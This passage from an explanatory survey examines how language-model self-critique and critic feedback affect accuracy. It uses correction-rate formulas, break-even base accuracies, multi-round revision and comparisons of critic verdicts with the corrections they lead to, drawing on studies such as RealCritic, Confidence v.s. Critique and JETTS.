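The average depends heavily on the two doubtful datasets, ARC and College Math. Without them, self-critique lowers o1-mini's score by 2.9 points and the other five models' scores by between 2.1 and 6.7. The evidence that o1-mini could correct competition mathematics is fairly good, but the evidence that it improved its own answers in general is much weaker.

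### Newer models

All six models date from 2024, and most published RealCritic scores are still for models from that year. The follow-up paper adds o1-mini, which scored 51.6% on the all-wrong set, and a version of Qwen2.5-72B that the researchers trained to write better critiques. Training raised Qwen's score on that set from 39.7% to 50.0%.

They also report that training helped Qwen review its own answers, raising the score from 61.7% to 62.9%. Both scores are for answers that had been reviewed. Qwen's first attempts scored 64.0% in the original paper, so even the trained critic seems to have left the answers slightly worse than they were before review.

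Other tests suggest that newer models can gain from critiques, at least on some tasks. *ToolRM* (2025) uses Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, as the solver. The solver writes a function call (an instruction that makes a program do something), receives a short critique from another model and edits its call. Accuracy was 11.4 points higher with a critic trained for the job than with no critic. *RefCritic* also reports consistent gains on hard mathematics from trained critics, both when solvers revised their answers and when the researchers took a majority vote.

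In the newer RefineBench and Tanveer's pilot, the Gemini models gained a little from reviewing their own work, unlike most of the models in RealCritic. But the tests differ too much to show whether the models improved or the tests became easier.

### Three ways to run the loop

Methods that score critics by corrections differ in who writes the correction and how many corrections follow each critique. In RealCritic, the critic writes the correction itself. Other methods give every critique to a fixed solver, which revises the answer once. Some training methods have the solver revise the answer many times after the same critique and use the share of successful revisions as the score.

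| Who writes the correction | Score for one critique | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The critic | 0 or 1 | A good solver can score well with a poor critique |
| A fixed solver, once | 0 or 1 | One revision may be lucky or unlucky |
| A fixed solver, many times | Share of revisions that are right | Costs many times more computation |

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* uses a single revision, which the solver produces by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next word. This makes the result repeatable, but the revision may not be typical of what the solver would do with the same critique.

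The number of revisions matters most when researchers compare two critiques of the same answer. Suppose the solver repairs the answer 70% of the time after critique A and 40% of the time after critique B. If the solver revises once after each critique, A comes out ahead 42% of the time, B comes out ahead 12% of the time, and the rest are ties. With ten revisions after each, A comes out ahead 88% of the time and B 5%.

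One revision per answer is usually enough to compare critics over a whole benchmark, because random variation between revisions averages out over many answers. With a thousand answers, the measured average will typically be within two or three points of the true one. Repeated revisions are more worthwhile for rewarding individual critiques in training.

Which critic looks better can depend on who writes the correction. *Critique-RL*, which uses a separate solver, includes a case in which a partly trained critic spots the error but suggests a bad way to fix it. The solver follows the suggestion to a wrong answer, so the critic gets no credit. In RealCritic, the critic writes the correction itself, so one with the same weakness could ignore its own suggestion, solve the problem another way and get full credit. Tang and colleagues did check a sample of critiques for this shortcut.

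A separate solver can also correct an answer despite a bad critique. *Critique-RL* examined 600 critiques that had led the solver from a wrong answer to a right one. The critic had judged the answer correctly in 96.2% of them, and 93.3% were rated high quality, so about 40 of the corrections followed a critique that was not rated high quality. That share is small, but the critic had been trained both to judge answers and to give useful advice. A weaker critic would probably benefit from the solver's own skill more often.

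Scores also differ in the baseline they use to measure a gain. RealCritic compares self-critique with the model's first attempts, cross-critique with a 50% baseline, and the all-wrong set with zero. *ToolRM* reports a gain of 11.4 points over no critic but only 2.0 points over the same critic model before training, so the untrained critic accounts for about 9.4 points of the improvement. The first figure is relevant to whether a critic helps at all, and the second to whether training it was worthwhile.

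## How should right answers turned wrong be counted?

Very different revisions can have similar net effects. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their own answers without outside help. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B got 533 right both before and after revising, because it kept its first answer in almost every case. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 to 1,216, a net loss of four, after correcting 27 wrong answers and spoiling 31 right ones.

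Phi-4 changed 31 right answers to wrong ones, 2.5% of those it had right at first, and repaired 27 wrong answers, 27% of those it had wrong. It was about eleven times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it still ended with four fewer right answers because it started with more than twelve times as many right answers as wrong ones. The harm therefore depends on both the right-to-wrong rate and the base accuracy. A loss of four could easily be chance, and a token limit cut off the reasoning in about half of the first attempts.

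### Accuracy after revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, combine these quantities in one formula:

accuracy after revision = base accuracy × CL + (1 − base accuracy) × CS

CL, the "confidence level", is the share of initially right answers that are still right after revision, which equals one minus the right-to-wrong rate. CS, the "critique score", is the wrong-to-right rate, or the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision. The formula holds because every answer that is right after revision either started right and stayed right or started wrong and was corrected.

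Yang and colleagues tested 11 models on six datasets. Each model answered a question, then answered it again with its first answer in view. The researchers repeated this several times per question because a model can be right on one run and wrong on the next. Because there is no separate critic, CS covers both noticing an error and fixing it.

The models are now old, but two of them show well how the formula works. Per 1,000 GSM8K questions, the published rates come to:

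| | Right at first | Spoiled | Repaired | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 936 | 30 | 15 | 921 |
| Llama3-8B | 710 | 59 | 130 | 781 |

GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers (CL) and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones (CS). Llama3-8B spoiled a much larger share of its right answers, keeping 91.7%, but it corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones. It also started with far more wrong answers, and its accuracy rose 7.1 points while GPT-4 Turbo's fell 1.5.

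### The break-even point

Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the solver spoils exactly as many answers as it repairs. With a for base accuracy, that means

a × (1 − CL) = (1 − a) × CS

Collecting the terms in a gives a × (1 − CL + CS) = CS, so the break-even point is

a = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Revising lowers a solver's accuracy if its base accuracy is above the break-even point and raises it if its base accuracy is below. For GPT-4 Turbo the break-even point is 0.239 / 0.271, or about 88%, and its base accuracy was higher, at 93.6%. For Llama3-8B it is 0.449 / 0.532, or about 84%, and its base accuracy was well below that, at 71.0%. If the two models had swapped base accuracies but kept their own rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones, GPT-4 Turbo would have gained 4.7 points and Llama3-8B would have lost 4.9.

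Equivalently, revision helps only if the wrong-to-right rate is more than a / (1 − a) times the right-to-wrong rate, where a is the solver's accuracy before revision. The ratio of the two rates must be above 1 for a solver with 50% accuracy, above 9 at 90%, and above 19 at 95%.

Zhang published counts for newer models, from which the break-even points below follow. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

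| Model and task | Base accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Break-even point | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 86% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |

On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected a larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but it also turned nearly four times as large a share of its right answers wrong, and ended up worse off. Llama-3.1-8B turned almost a fifth of its right answers wrong and still gained by far the most, because it had so few right answers to begin with. Its initial accuracy of 17% is suspiciously low, though. Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% on GSM8K for Llama3-8B, an earlier model of the same size, so Zhang's setup probably lowered the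 accuracy of the first answers, and part of the gain may only make up for that.

Across all of Zhang's tests, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

The break-even point treats a spoiled answer and a repaired one as equally important, but a spoiled answer may matter more, for instance if people already rely on the answers a system gets right. Zhang therefore gives a more general score that counts each spoiled answer λ times as much as a repaired one, which changes the break-even point to CS / (λ × (1 − CL) + CS). For Llama3-8B on GSM8K, it falls from 84% to 73% with λ = 2 and to 64% with λ = 3. At a base accuracy of 71.0%, revising would still be worthwhile with λ = 2 but not with λ = 3. Zhang's experiments use only λ = 1, which amounts to plain accuracy.

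### The relative self-correction score

It is hard to rank models by a pair of rates, since one model may have the higher CL and another the higher CS. Accuracy after revision is a single number, but it mostly reflects how good the first answers were. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo finished ahead of Llama3-8B even though revising had lowered its accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore propose a relative self-correction score, which places the accuracy after revision between a lowest and a highest plausible value.

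To find those limits, they assume that CS is never higher than base accuracy and that CL is never lower. The worst case is then a CS of 0 and a CL equal to base accuracy, which gives an accuracy of a². The best case is a CL of 1 and a CS equal to base accuracy, which gives 2a − a². The score is

(accuracy after revision − a²) / (2a − 2a²)

It equals 0.5 when revision changes nothing, and higher is better. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B scored 67.3 out of 100 and GPT-4 Turbo 38.1.

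The assumption does not always hold, even in their own results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo got 85.0% right at first. If it had ignored its first answers and tried again, it would be expected to keep at least 85% of its right answers, because a model tends to get the same questions right each time. Its CL was only 81.7%, so it kept fewer right answers when asked to reconsider than it would be expected to keep by starting over.

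A bigger problem is that the score still depends on base accuracy, whose influence it was designed to remove. It can be rewritten as 0.5 + Δ/(2a(1 − a)), where a is base accuracy and Δ is the change in accuracy, which also depends on a. With GPT-4 Turbo's CL and CS, a solver with a base accuracy of 71.0% would score about 61 instead of 38. The score is a fair measure of how much of the available room a revision used, but the two rates are more informative for comparing how well two models correct themselves.

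### Prompts that raise one rate and lower the other

A developer might hope to find a prompt that makes a solver repair more and spoil less. Yang and colleagues tried three with Llama3-8B. The baseline just asked the question again, the confident prompt told the model that its answer was probably right, and the critical prompt began with "Are you sure?" and told it to reconsider. On GSM8K the results were as follows, with the last two accuracies calculated from the formula:

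| Prompt | CL | CS | Break-even point | Accuracy after revision (71.0% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84% | 78.1% |
| Confident | 93.5% | 32.9% | 84% | 75.9% |
| Critical | 77.7% | 47.9% | 68% | 69.1% |

The critical prompt raised CS by 3 points and lowered CL by 14, which turned a gain of 7 points into a loss of 2. Averaged over GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU, it moved CL from 90.9% to 67.8% and CS from 29.3% to 48.7%, while the confident prompt raised CL to 96.2% and lowered CS to 14.6%. CL also rose and CS fell as more of the worked examples in the prompt showed a model keeping a right answer.

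This is probably because a prompt changes how readily the solver gives up its answer, without making it better at picking which answers to give up. A solver that gives up its answers more readily changes more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

In 2026 Zhang found much the same on BoolQ with 11 models and five instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The instructions that pushed hardest for a change added more spoiled answers than repaired ones. Each model's first answers were the same under every instruction, so the differences come from the instruction alone. Yang and colleagues raised both rates together, but only by training the model on examples of kept and corrected answers.

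### Shares of what?

In Zhang's test of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, 44 answers went from right to wrong, which is 19.1% of the initially right answers but only 3.3% of all the questions. Papers often give these two kinds of percentage nearly the same label.

The difference matters in RealCritic, where Tang and colleagues split each model's change in accuracy into a wrong-to-right part and a right-to-wrong part. For o1-mini reviewing its own answers, the wrong-to-right figures are 25.85% on ARC and 24.37% on College Math. A reader could easily take the ARC figure to mean that o1-mini repaired about a quarter of its wrong answers.

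The 25.85% cannot be a share of the initially wrong answers. o1-mini got 68.1% of the ARC questions right at first, so 31.9% were wrong. Repairing a quarter of those could have raised accuracy by at most about 8 points, but it rose by 19.4. The 25.85% must therefore be a share of all the questions. The question counts also support this, since RealCritic has 263 ARC questions and 68 of them make 25.85%, whereas no whole number of the 84 wrong answers does.

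With this reading, the published accuracies are enough to reconstruct all the counts:

| | ARC | College Math |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 263 | 279 |
| Right at first | 179 | 56 |
| Wrong to right | 68 | 68 |
| Right to wrong | 17 | 1 |
| Right after revision | 230 | 123 |
| Wrong-to-right rate | 81% | 30% |
| Right-to-wrong rate | 9.5% | 1.8% |

On ARC, o1-mini thus repaired four in five of its wrong answers, not one in four. Some of the 68 answers counted as repaired on each dataset may have been right from the start, if the grader misread o1-mini's first answers.

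The other RealCritic figures are also shares of all answers, so they need the same conversion. When the models reviewed other models' answers, half of which were wrong to begin with, they corrected 30% to 45% of all answers on ARC and GSM8K, or roughly 60% to 90% of the wrong ones. On GPQA and MMLU-STEM, they spoiled 15% to 30% of all answers, or roughly 30% to 60% of the right ones. When reviewing their own answers, most models corrected less than 5% of all answers and often spoiled more than 10%.

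To convert shares of all questions into rates, divide by the size of the group the answers came from:

- right-to-wrong rate = share of all questions that went from right to wrong / base accuracy
- wrong-to-right rate = share of all questions that went from wrong to right / (1 − base accuracy)

When a paper does not say whether its figures are rates or shares of all questions, subtracting the right-to-wrong figure from the wrong-to-right one usually shows which they are. If the result matches the change in accuracy, the figures are shares of all questions. A single paper can use both. Zhang, for example, reports rates in the tables but shares of all questions in the chart that compares prompts.

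### Why a balanced test set understates the harm

On a balanced set like RealCritic's, where half the initial answers are right, the gain in accuracy is half the difference between the wrong-to-right rate and the right-to-wrong rate. A critic therefore improves accuracy whenever the first rate is higher than the second, which is an easy standard to meet. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the wrong-to-right rate has to be nine times the right-to-wrong rate to keep accuracy unchanged.

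GPT-4 Turbo's rates of correcting wrong answers and turning right ones wrong on GSM8K would have raised accuracy by 10.4 points on a balanced set, where half the initial answers are right. The gain would have been 2.2 points for a solver with a base accuracy of 80%, and accuracy would have fallen by 0.5 points at a base of 90% and 1.8 points at 95%. Tanveer's pilot was also nearly balanced, and the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewing its own work give a break-even base accuracy of about 76%. The counts are too small to trust the exact figure, but the model's gain would probably not carry over to an easier set of problems.

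Balanced sets do have the advantage of containing more wrong answers. A strong solver makes few mistakes, so testing it on its own answers gives only a rough estimate of how often it can repair them. Phi-4-reasoning-plus got only 99 of 1,319 GSM8K answers wrong. It corrected 27% of them, but its true wrong-to-right rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 36%. Researchers can measure both the wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong rates on a balanced set and then put the solver's real base accuracy into the formula.

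This conversion works only if the rates stay the same on the solver's own answers, and they may not. RealCritic's right answers come from weak models, and critics probably turn a larger share of them wrong than they would of a strong model's right answers. That would make the converted figure too pessimistic.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to repair. It found that calculation slips, which a model can often fix by checking its arithmetic, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of a DeepSeek model's. Most of the other errors were in setting up the problem or in logic. If this pattern is general, the wrong-to-right rate falls as solvers improve, and so does the break-even point.

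Yang and colleagues' figures show no clear pattern of that kind. Llama3-70B got 90.7% of GSM8K right at first and still repaired 48.1% of its errors, slightly more than Llama3-8B. Qwen2.5-72B got 95.7% right at first and repaired only 7.5% of its errors, but it kept 99.9% of its right answers, so its accuracy still rose slightly. How readily a model changes its answers seems to depend at least as much on its family as on how strong it is.

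### What happens over repeated rounds

If CL and CS stayed the same in every round, the formula could be applied repeatedly, each time starting from the previous round's accuracy. Accuracy would then move toward the break-even point, from above or below, and settle there. Yang and colleagues measured the first revision in the table below, and the later ones are projections.

| GSM8K accuracy | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After many rounds |
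|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 84.4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes in the first round, and later rounds add less and less. A solver whose accuracy falls in the first round keeps getting worse. Even after accuracy settles, the solver still turns as many right answers wrong as it corrects, so whether its final answer to a particular question is right depends on when the developer stops.

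*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) ran up to three rounds of correction with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks, and the first round gave most of the improvement. When every new answer replaced the old one, the smaller model kept improving, while the larger one peaked in the second round and slipped slightly in the third. Under a stricter rule that accepted a new answer only if it scored higher on an automatic check, later rounds brought no further gain.

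Researchers who count only corrected errors can miss right answers that were changed to wrong ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports the share of errors corrected by the end of each round. The DeepSeek model stopped at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5 reached 68% and Claude 61% by the third. These figures leave out right answers that became wrong, so they don't show whether more rounds improve accuracy, which can fall even as the share of corrected errors rises.

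In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a small model write eight solutions to each problem and revise each solution for four rounds, and took a majority vote on the final answers. They counted a recovery when the majority answer went from wrong to right in a round and a regression when it went from right to wrong, and reported both as shares of all questions. Recoveries continued in the later rounds, and regressions stayed limited.

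Individual solutions did worse than the majority vote, and for some models and rounds, revision turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. In one geometry problem with the answer 28°, a solution was right in the second and third rounds but changed to 112° in the fourth, and the critique missed the mistake. Five of the other seven solutions ended on 28°, so the majority answer was still right. A developer who runs only one solution through the same loop has no majority vote to correct such a mistake.

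More rounds did not reliably help the vote either. With eight solutions per problem on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% after two rounds, 35.0% after three, 42.5% after four and 40.0% after five. Each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so noise probably explains much of the variation.

The projection above assumes that the solver is as good at recognizing a right answer in the fifth round as in the first. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, found that it gets worse. They tested eight open models on six benchmarks in a loop where the model writes a solution one step at a time and judges whether it is right. If it rejects the solution, it identifies the first wrong step, goes back to the step before and continues from there. Over successive rounds, the models rejected more of the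 wrong answers but also more of the right ones. A right answer that the model rejects is revised and may become wrong.

On average, the models spoiled 10.9% of their initially right answers and repaired 6.2% of their initially wrong ones. At those rates, revision lowers the accuracy of any solver that starts above about 36%. Samanta and colleagues also had the model judge each answer nine times. When they revised an answer only if all nine judgments rejected it, the models spoiled 6.0% and repaired 3.5%. When a single rejection was enough, they spoiled 21.4% and repaired 8.1%. Changing the number of rejections required moved both figures in the same direction, as changing the prompts did.

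The losses were concentrated in certain endings of the loop:

| How the loop ended | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepted its answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected its answer but found no wrong step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The model ran out of rounds | 77.4% | 5.4% |

The 77.4% covers only the answers that the model never accepted, so it is not the chance that a typical right answer is lost after several rounds. Samanta and colleagues also subtract the figure for spoiled answers from the figure for repaired ones and call the result "net lift", for example +3.9% for accepted answers. Net lift equals the change in accuracy only if both figures are shares of the same total, and under the paper's definitions they are not. If the figures are rates, revision would have lowered accuracy among the accepted answers whenever more than about 72% of them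 were right at first.

Their remedy avoids most of the damage without improving the model's judgment. If the model has not accepted an answer when the loop ends, the loop returns the first answer instead of the last. This loses the few repairs made in those cases. With this rule, the loop repaired more answers than it spoiled in nearly every round, while without it the loop mostly spoiled more than it repaired.

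## How well do the two measures agree?

Verdict accuracy and accuracy after correction roughly agree when researchers compare strong models with weak ones, but they often disagree about critics of similar strength. Verdict accuracy doesn't measure how often the solver fixes answers the critic rightly rejected or spoils answers the critic wrongly rejected. Both measures can be written as a pair of formulas, which show when the measures should agree.

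### Linking the measures

The formulas use five quantities:

- p is the base accuracy
- r is the critic's recall
- f is its false alarm rate
- g is the repair chance, the share of rightly flagged wrong answers that the solver corrects
- b is the spoiling chance, the share of wrongly flagged right answers that the solver turns wrong

verdict accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r

accuracy after correction = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)rg

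In the second formula, a right answer becomes wrong only if the critic flags it and the solver then spoils it, which has probability fb. A wrong answer becomes right only if the critic flags it and the solver repairs it, which has probability rg.

Suppose critic A is very good at spotting errors but explains them badly, while critic B has worse judgment but gives useful advice.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
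|---|---|---|
| Recall (r) | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate (f) | 10% | 30% |
| Repair chance (g) | 20% | 70% |
| Spoiling chance (b) | 50% | 20% |
| Verdict accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy after correction, base accuracy 50% | 56.5% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy after correction, base accuracy 90% | 87.3% | 89.5% |

Out of 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, critic A flags 450 wrong answers and 50 right ones. The solver then repairs 90 of the wrong answers and spoils 25 of the right ones. Critic B flags 350 wrong answers and 150 right ones, and the solver repairs 245 and spoils 30. A's verdicts are more accurate by 20 points (90% against 70%), but B's feedback raises the solver's accuracy by 15 points more (21.5 against 6.5).

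Critic B improves the results only when base accuracy is below about 89%, and critic A only when it is below about 78%, so both make the results worse at 90%. A's corrected answers are better than B's only when base accuracy is above about 97%, where using neither critic would be best.

The two measures are sure to rank critics the same way in one special case. If the repair chance and the spoiling chance both equal some number k, and k is the same for every critic, the second formula reduces to

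accuracy after correction = p + k × (verdict accuracy − p)

If a solver is as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one, the critic with the better verdicts always leads to the better corrections. Such a solver would be poor, though, so this case is probably rare.

The rankings can also differ when the critics' explanations are equally useful. Suppose a solver repairs half of the wrong answers that any critic flags and spoils a tenth of the right ones. A suspicious critic has 90% recall and a 50% false alarm rate, and a cautious one has 50% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. If half the answers are wrong, the cautious critic has slightly better verdict accuracy (72.5% versus 70%), but the suspicious one leads to more right answers after correction (70% versus about 62%). Its false alarms do little harm because this solver usually leaves right answers unchanged.

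In practice, the chance that a flagged wrong answer gets repaired also varies between critics. In Tanveer's pilot, the same solver repaired wrong answers about twice as often when gpt-oss-20b had flagged them as when the solver had flagged them itself.

### When unflagged answers change

The second formula assumes that the solver keeps every answer the critic passes. This is true when a developer sends only rejected answers back for revision, but a model that reconsiders all its answers may also fix or spoil some it never flagged.

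The terminal agents described earlier show how large the difference can be. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 40.6% of its first complete attempts right. Its checks then exposed 48.9% of the errors, and it repaired 67.9% of those. Assuming no spoiled attempts, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 60%, but the agent reached 77%.

Most of the missing 17 points probably come from errors that the agent found later. The researchers labelled only the first round of checks after the complete attempt, but an agent that finds nothing wrong at first can keep working and testing. A single verdict therefore understates how much an agent can correct when it has many chances to check its work.

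### Three kinds of agreement

Researchers can mean different things when they say the two measures agree. On a single answer, the measures agree if a right verdict leads to a right final answer. With half the answers being judged wrong, this happens for 60% of critic A's right verdicts and 85% of critic B's.

The two measures agree in ranking when critics with better verdicts also lead to better corrections on average. Both measures can rank critics the same way even if many correct verdicts don't lead to better corrections, as long as this happens about equally often for every critic.

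The two measures agree in training if teaching a critic to give better verdicts also improves the corrections it leads to. Rankings of existing models cannot show this, since a strong model may be good at both tasks without one skill causing the other. Ordinary fine-tuning produced superficial critiques in *RefCritic*'s preliminary experiment, which suggests some caution.

The terminal-agent researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on a stronger model's checks and repairs of the Qwen models' own attempts. After training, the average gain from the first complete attempt to the final result rose from 19.7 to 27.0 points. But the models were trained on checking and repairing together, so the result does not show whether better checking alone would have helped.

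### Evidence from single answers

To link each verdict to its outcome, the terminal-agent researchers had three language models read the record of every run, mark the point where the agent first had a complete attempt, and label the results of its own checks after that. They rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the benchmark's official test on it.

When the checks exposed a real error, the agents repaired it 49% of the time on average, with rates from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. In one successful case, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks proofs. Its first version did not compile. The error message gave the faulty line and the two expressions that did not match, and the agent replaced that step. Many critics give a verdict without this kind of explanation.

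*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) looks at five models that reconsider their own answers. On MalAlgoQA, a task with objectively right answers, the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They clearly had some ability to tell the two apart, yet their accuracy barely changed. On IMDb, where the ratings are subjective, they revised wrong answers only about 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones.

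The break-even condition from the previous section helps explain why even a large ratio may bring no gain. In terms of flags and repairs, revision raises accuracy only if

r / f > [p / (1 − p)] × (b / g)

The paper puts the chance that a random second guess corrects a wrong answer, g, at one third. When a question has only one right option, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, so b is 1. With these values, a model with 50% base accuracy must revise wrong answers more than 3 times as often as right ones to improve its accuracy. The ratio has to exceed 9 at 75% base accuracy and 21 at 87.5%. A model that detects its errors fairly well but guesses at the replacement could therefore easily gain nothing.

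*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) finds that a model's internal activity contains information about repair that its verdict does not include. The researchers trained simple classifiers on this activity after the model had answered. The classifiers predicted more accurately than the model's visible behavior whether its second answer would be right, both for wrong answers it had rejected and for wrong answers it had approved. The model changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had rejected, but a changed answer was not necessarily right.

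### Does explaining the error help?

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) test how much a model must understand about an error before that knowledge is useful. They collected 1,821 records of agents working on six kinds of tasks, including text adventure games, household chores and travel planning. People and language models labelled the mistakes in each record.

A model first reads a record and says whether anything went wrong, at which steps, and what the mistake was. These answers correspond roughly to a verdict, a location and an explanation. An agent then receives the record as past experience and faces a situation in which it could make the same kind of mistake. The researchers count how often it avoids the mistake.

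The results below are for mistakes made in a single step, such as ignoring a warning. Each row requires everything in the row above it.

| What the model got right | Cases | Mistake avoided | Mistake avoided in all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something went wrong | 3,302 | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Also the location | 745 | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Also the explanation | 363 | 48.5% | 37.3% |

We can learn almost nothing from a right verdict alone here because the models almost always gave one. The 13.5-point gap in the first row is not statistically significant (p = 0.43), so the group with a wrong verdict must be tiny. Avoidance was clearly more common when the analysis was fully correct.

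The middle row is stranger, since the models that found the right steps did slightly worse than the rest. The loss comes from the 382 of 745 correctly located cases where the explanation was wrong. In those, the agent avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time, which may be because it knew where it went wrong but learned the wrong lesson from the explanation.

I would not take this as proof that good explanations cause agents to avoid mistakes, because some mistakes may be easier both to explain and to avoid. The experiment covers only two base models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, and measures behavior in a later situation instead of a corrected answer. The researchers checked the automatic labels for avoidance and found 81.8% of them correct. Still, the result fits the example, where critic A's flags were accurate but its advice was poor.

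### Models that detect more do not always repair more

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the source of the previous section's error types, is the study most directly designed to compare detection and correction. It measures them separately on 500 harder problems from GSM8K. Each model solved the problems, then reviewed only the ones it got wrong. One prompt asked whether the solution was correct. Another told the model to check each step and correct any errors. A third also included the model's own guess about where the error was.

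| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Detected | 81.5% | 10.1% | 56.7% |
| Corrected | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
| Corrected with a guess at the location | 15.5% | 12.8% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku detected one-eighth as large a share of its errors as GPT-3.5 did, but corrected a slightly larger share. If it had changed only the answers it flagged, it could have corrected at most 10.1% of its errors, so it must have corrected many answers that it had called correct when asked for a verdict. A model can respond to the correction prompt by working through the problem again whether or not it sees an error, so the assumption that models leave unflagged answers unchanged fails here too.

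*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* shows that a very large difference in detection need not produce a noticeable difference in correction. It also concludes that the two are largely independent, but its data are too limited to support that. It covers only three models, all old, and with 30 errors, DeepSeek's true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%. The correction rates for GPT-3.5 and Claude are also too close to tell apart.

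The paper also says that location hints hurt every model, but its table shows DeepSeek going from 5 corrections to 8. That change is small enough to be due to chance.

The larger weakness is that the researchers tested detection only on wrong answers, so the false alarm rates are unknown. GPT-3.5's 81.5% detection rate may reflect a tendency to call any answer wrong as much as an ability to spot errors, and these results are not enough to calculate its verdict accuracy.

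The terminal agents give a broader comparison with current models, and their false alarms are known. Across the ten agents, those that exposed a larger share of their errors tended to repair a smaller share of those errors. The correlation is −0.92, where −1 is a perfect inverse linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Qwen3.5-9B exposed 70% of its errors and repaired 24% of those, while GLM-5.2 exposed 54% and repaired 76% of those.

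Verdict accuracy, calculated from the published rates, was between about 66% and 75% for all ten. The gain from the first complete attempt to the final result varied far more, from 15 to 37 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest verdict accuracy and the largest gain.

This does not mean that noticing errors makes an agent worse at fixing them, because each agent checked its own work. A weak agent probably makes more blatant errors, such as a program that does not run. Those are easy to notice, but the agent may still be unable to fix them. A strong agent's remaining errors are likely to be subtler. To compare the agents as critics, the researchers would have to give them all the same attempts to check.

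### Judges that choose well but advise badly

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, give every critic the same first answers and have a separate solver write the corrections. Their benchmark, JETTS, uses mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks to test language models trained as judges.

In the reranking test, a judge tries to pick the best of ten answers. Its score is the share of the possible improvement over the solver's greedy-decoding answer that it achieves, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means it always picks the best answer. In the refinement test, the judge rates one answer and writes a critique, and the solver revises the answer. They can repeat this up to nine times before the judge picks a final answer from all the versions.

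Six judges took both tests:

| Judge | Reranking (0 = no gain) | Refinement (1 = no gain) |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.951 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.943 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | 0.966 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 0.996 |

The two measures rank the judges in almost opposite order. The three SFR judges were the best at choosing answers but had the three lowest refinement scores, while Themis was the worst at choosing answers and had the highest refinement score.

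Much of this reversal may come from how the refinement score is calculated. Zhou and colleagues divide the accuracy after refinement by the accuracy of the solver's first answer and, separately, by the accuracy the same judge reached by reranking, then keep the lower result. A judge that reranks well therefore needs higher accuracy after refinement to get the same score.

Suppose the solver's first answers are 60% right. Judge X reaches 66% by reranking and 63% by refinement, so it scores 63/66, or 0.95. Judge Y reaches 55% by reranking and 59% by refinement, so it scores 59/60, or 0.98. Judge Y scores higher even though its critiques lowered accuracy and Judge X's raised it.

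The two tests also require different judgments. For reranking, most judges compared answers in pairs, which worked better than rating them one at a time. For refinement, judges had to assess a single answer, and they were often so lenient that they gave top ratings to many of the ten answers. Six judges from three families are also too few for a reliable ranking.

The absence of any refinement score above 1 is better evidence. SFR-Judge 70B chose answers better than the best reward model in the test, which was trained only to score answers. But its critiques did not improve the results beyond the better of the solver's first answer and reranking. Zhou and colleagues found that refinement beat one of these alternatives on some datasets but never meaningfully beat both. A critique could therefore improve a first answer and still fail this test, because choosing among ten fresh answers is hard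 to beat.

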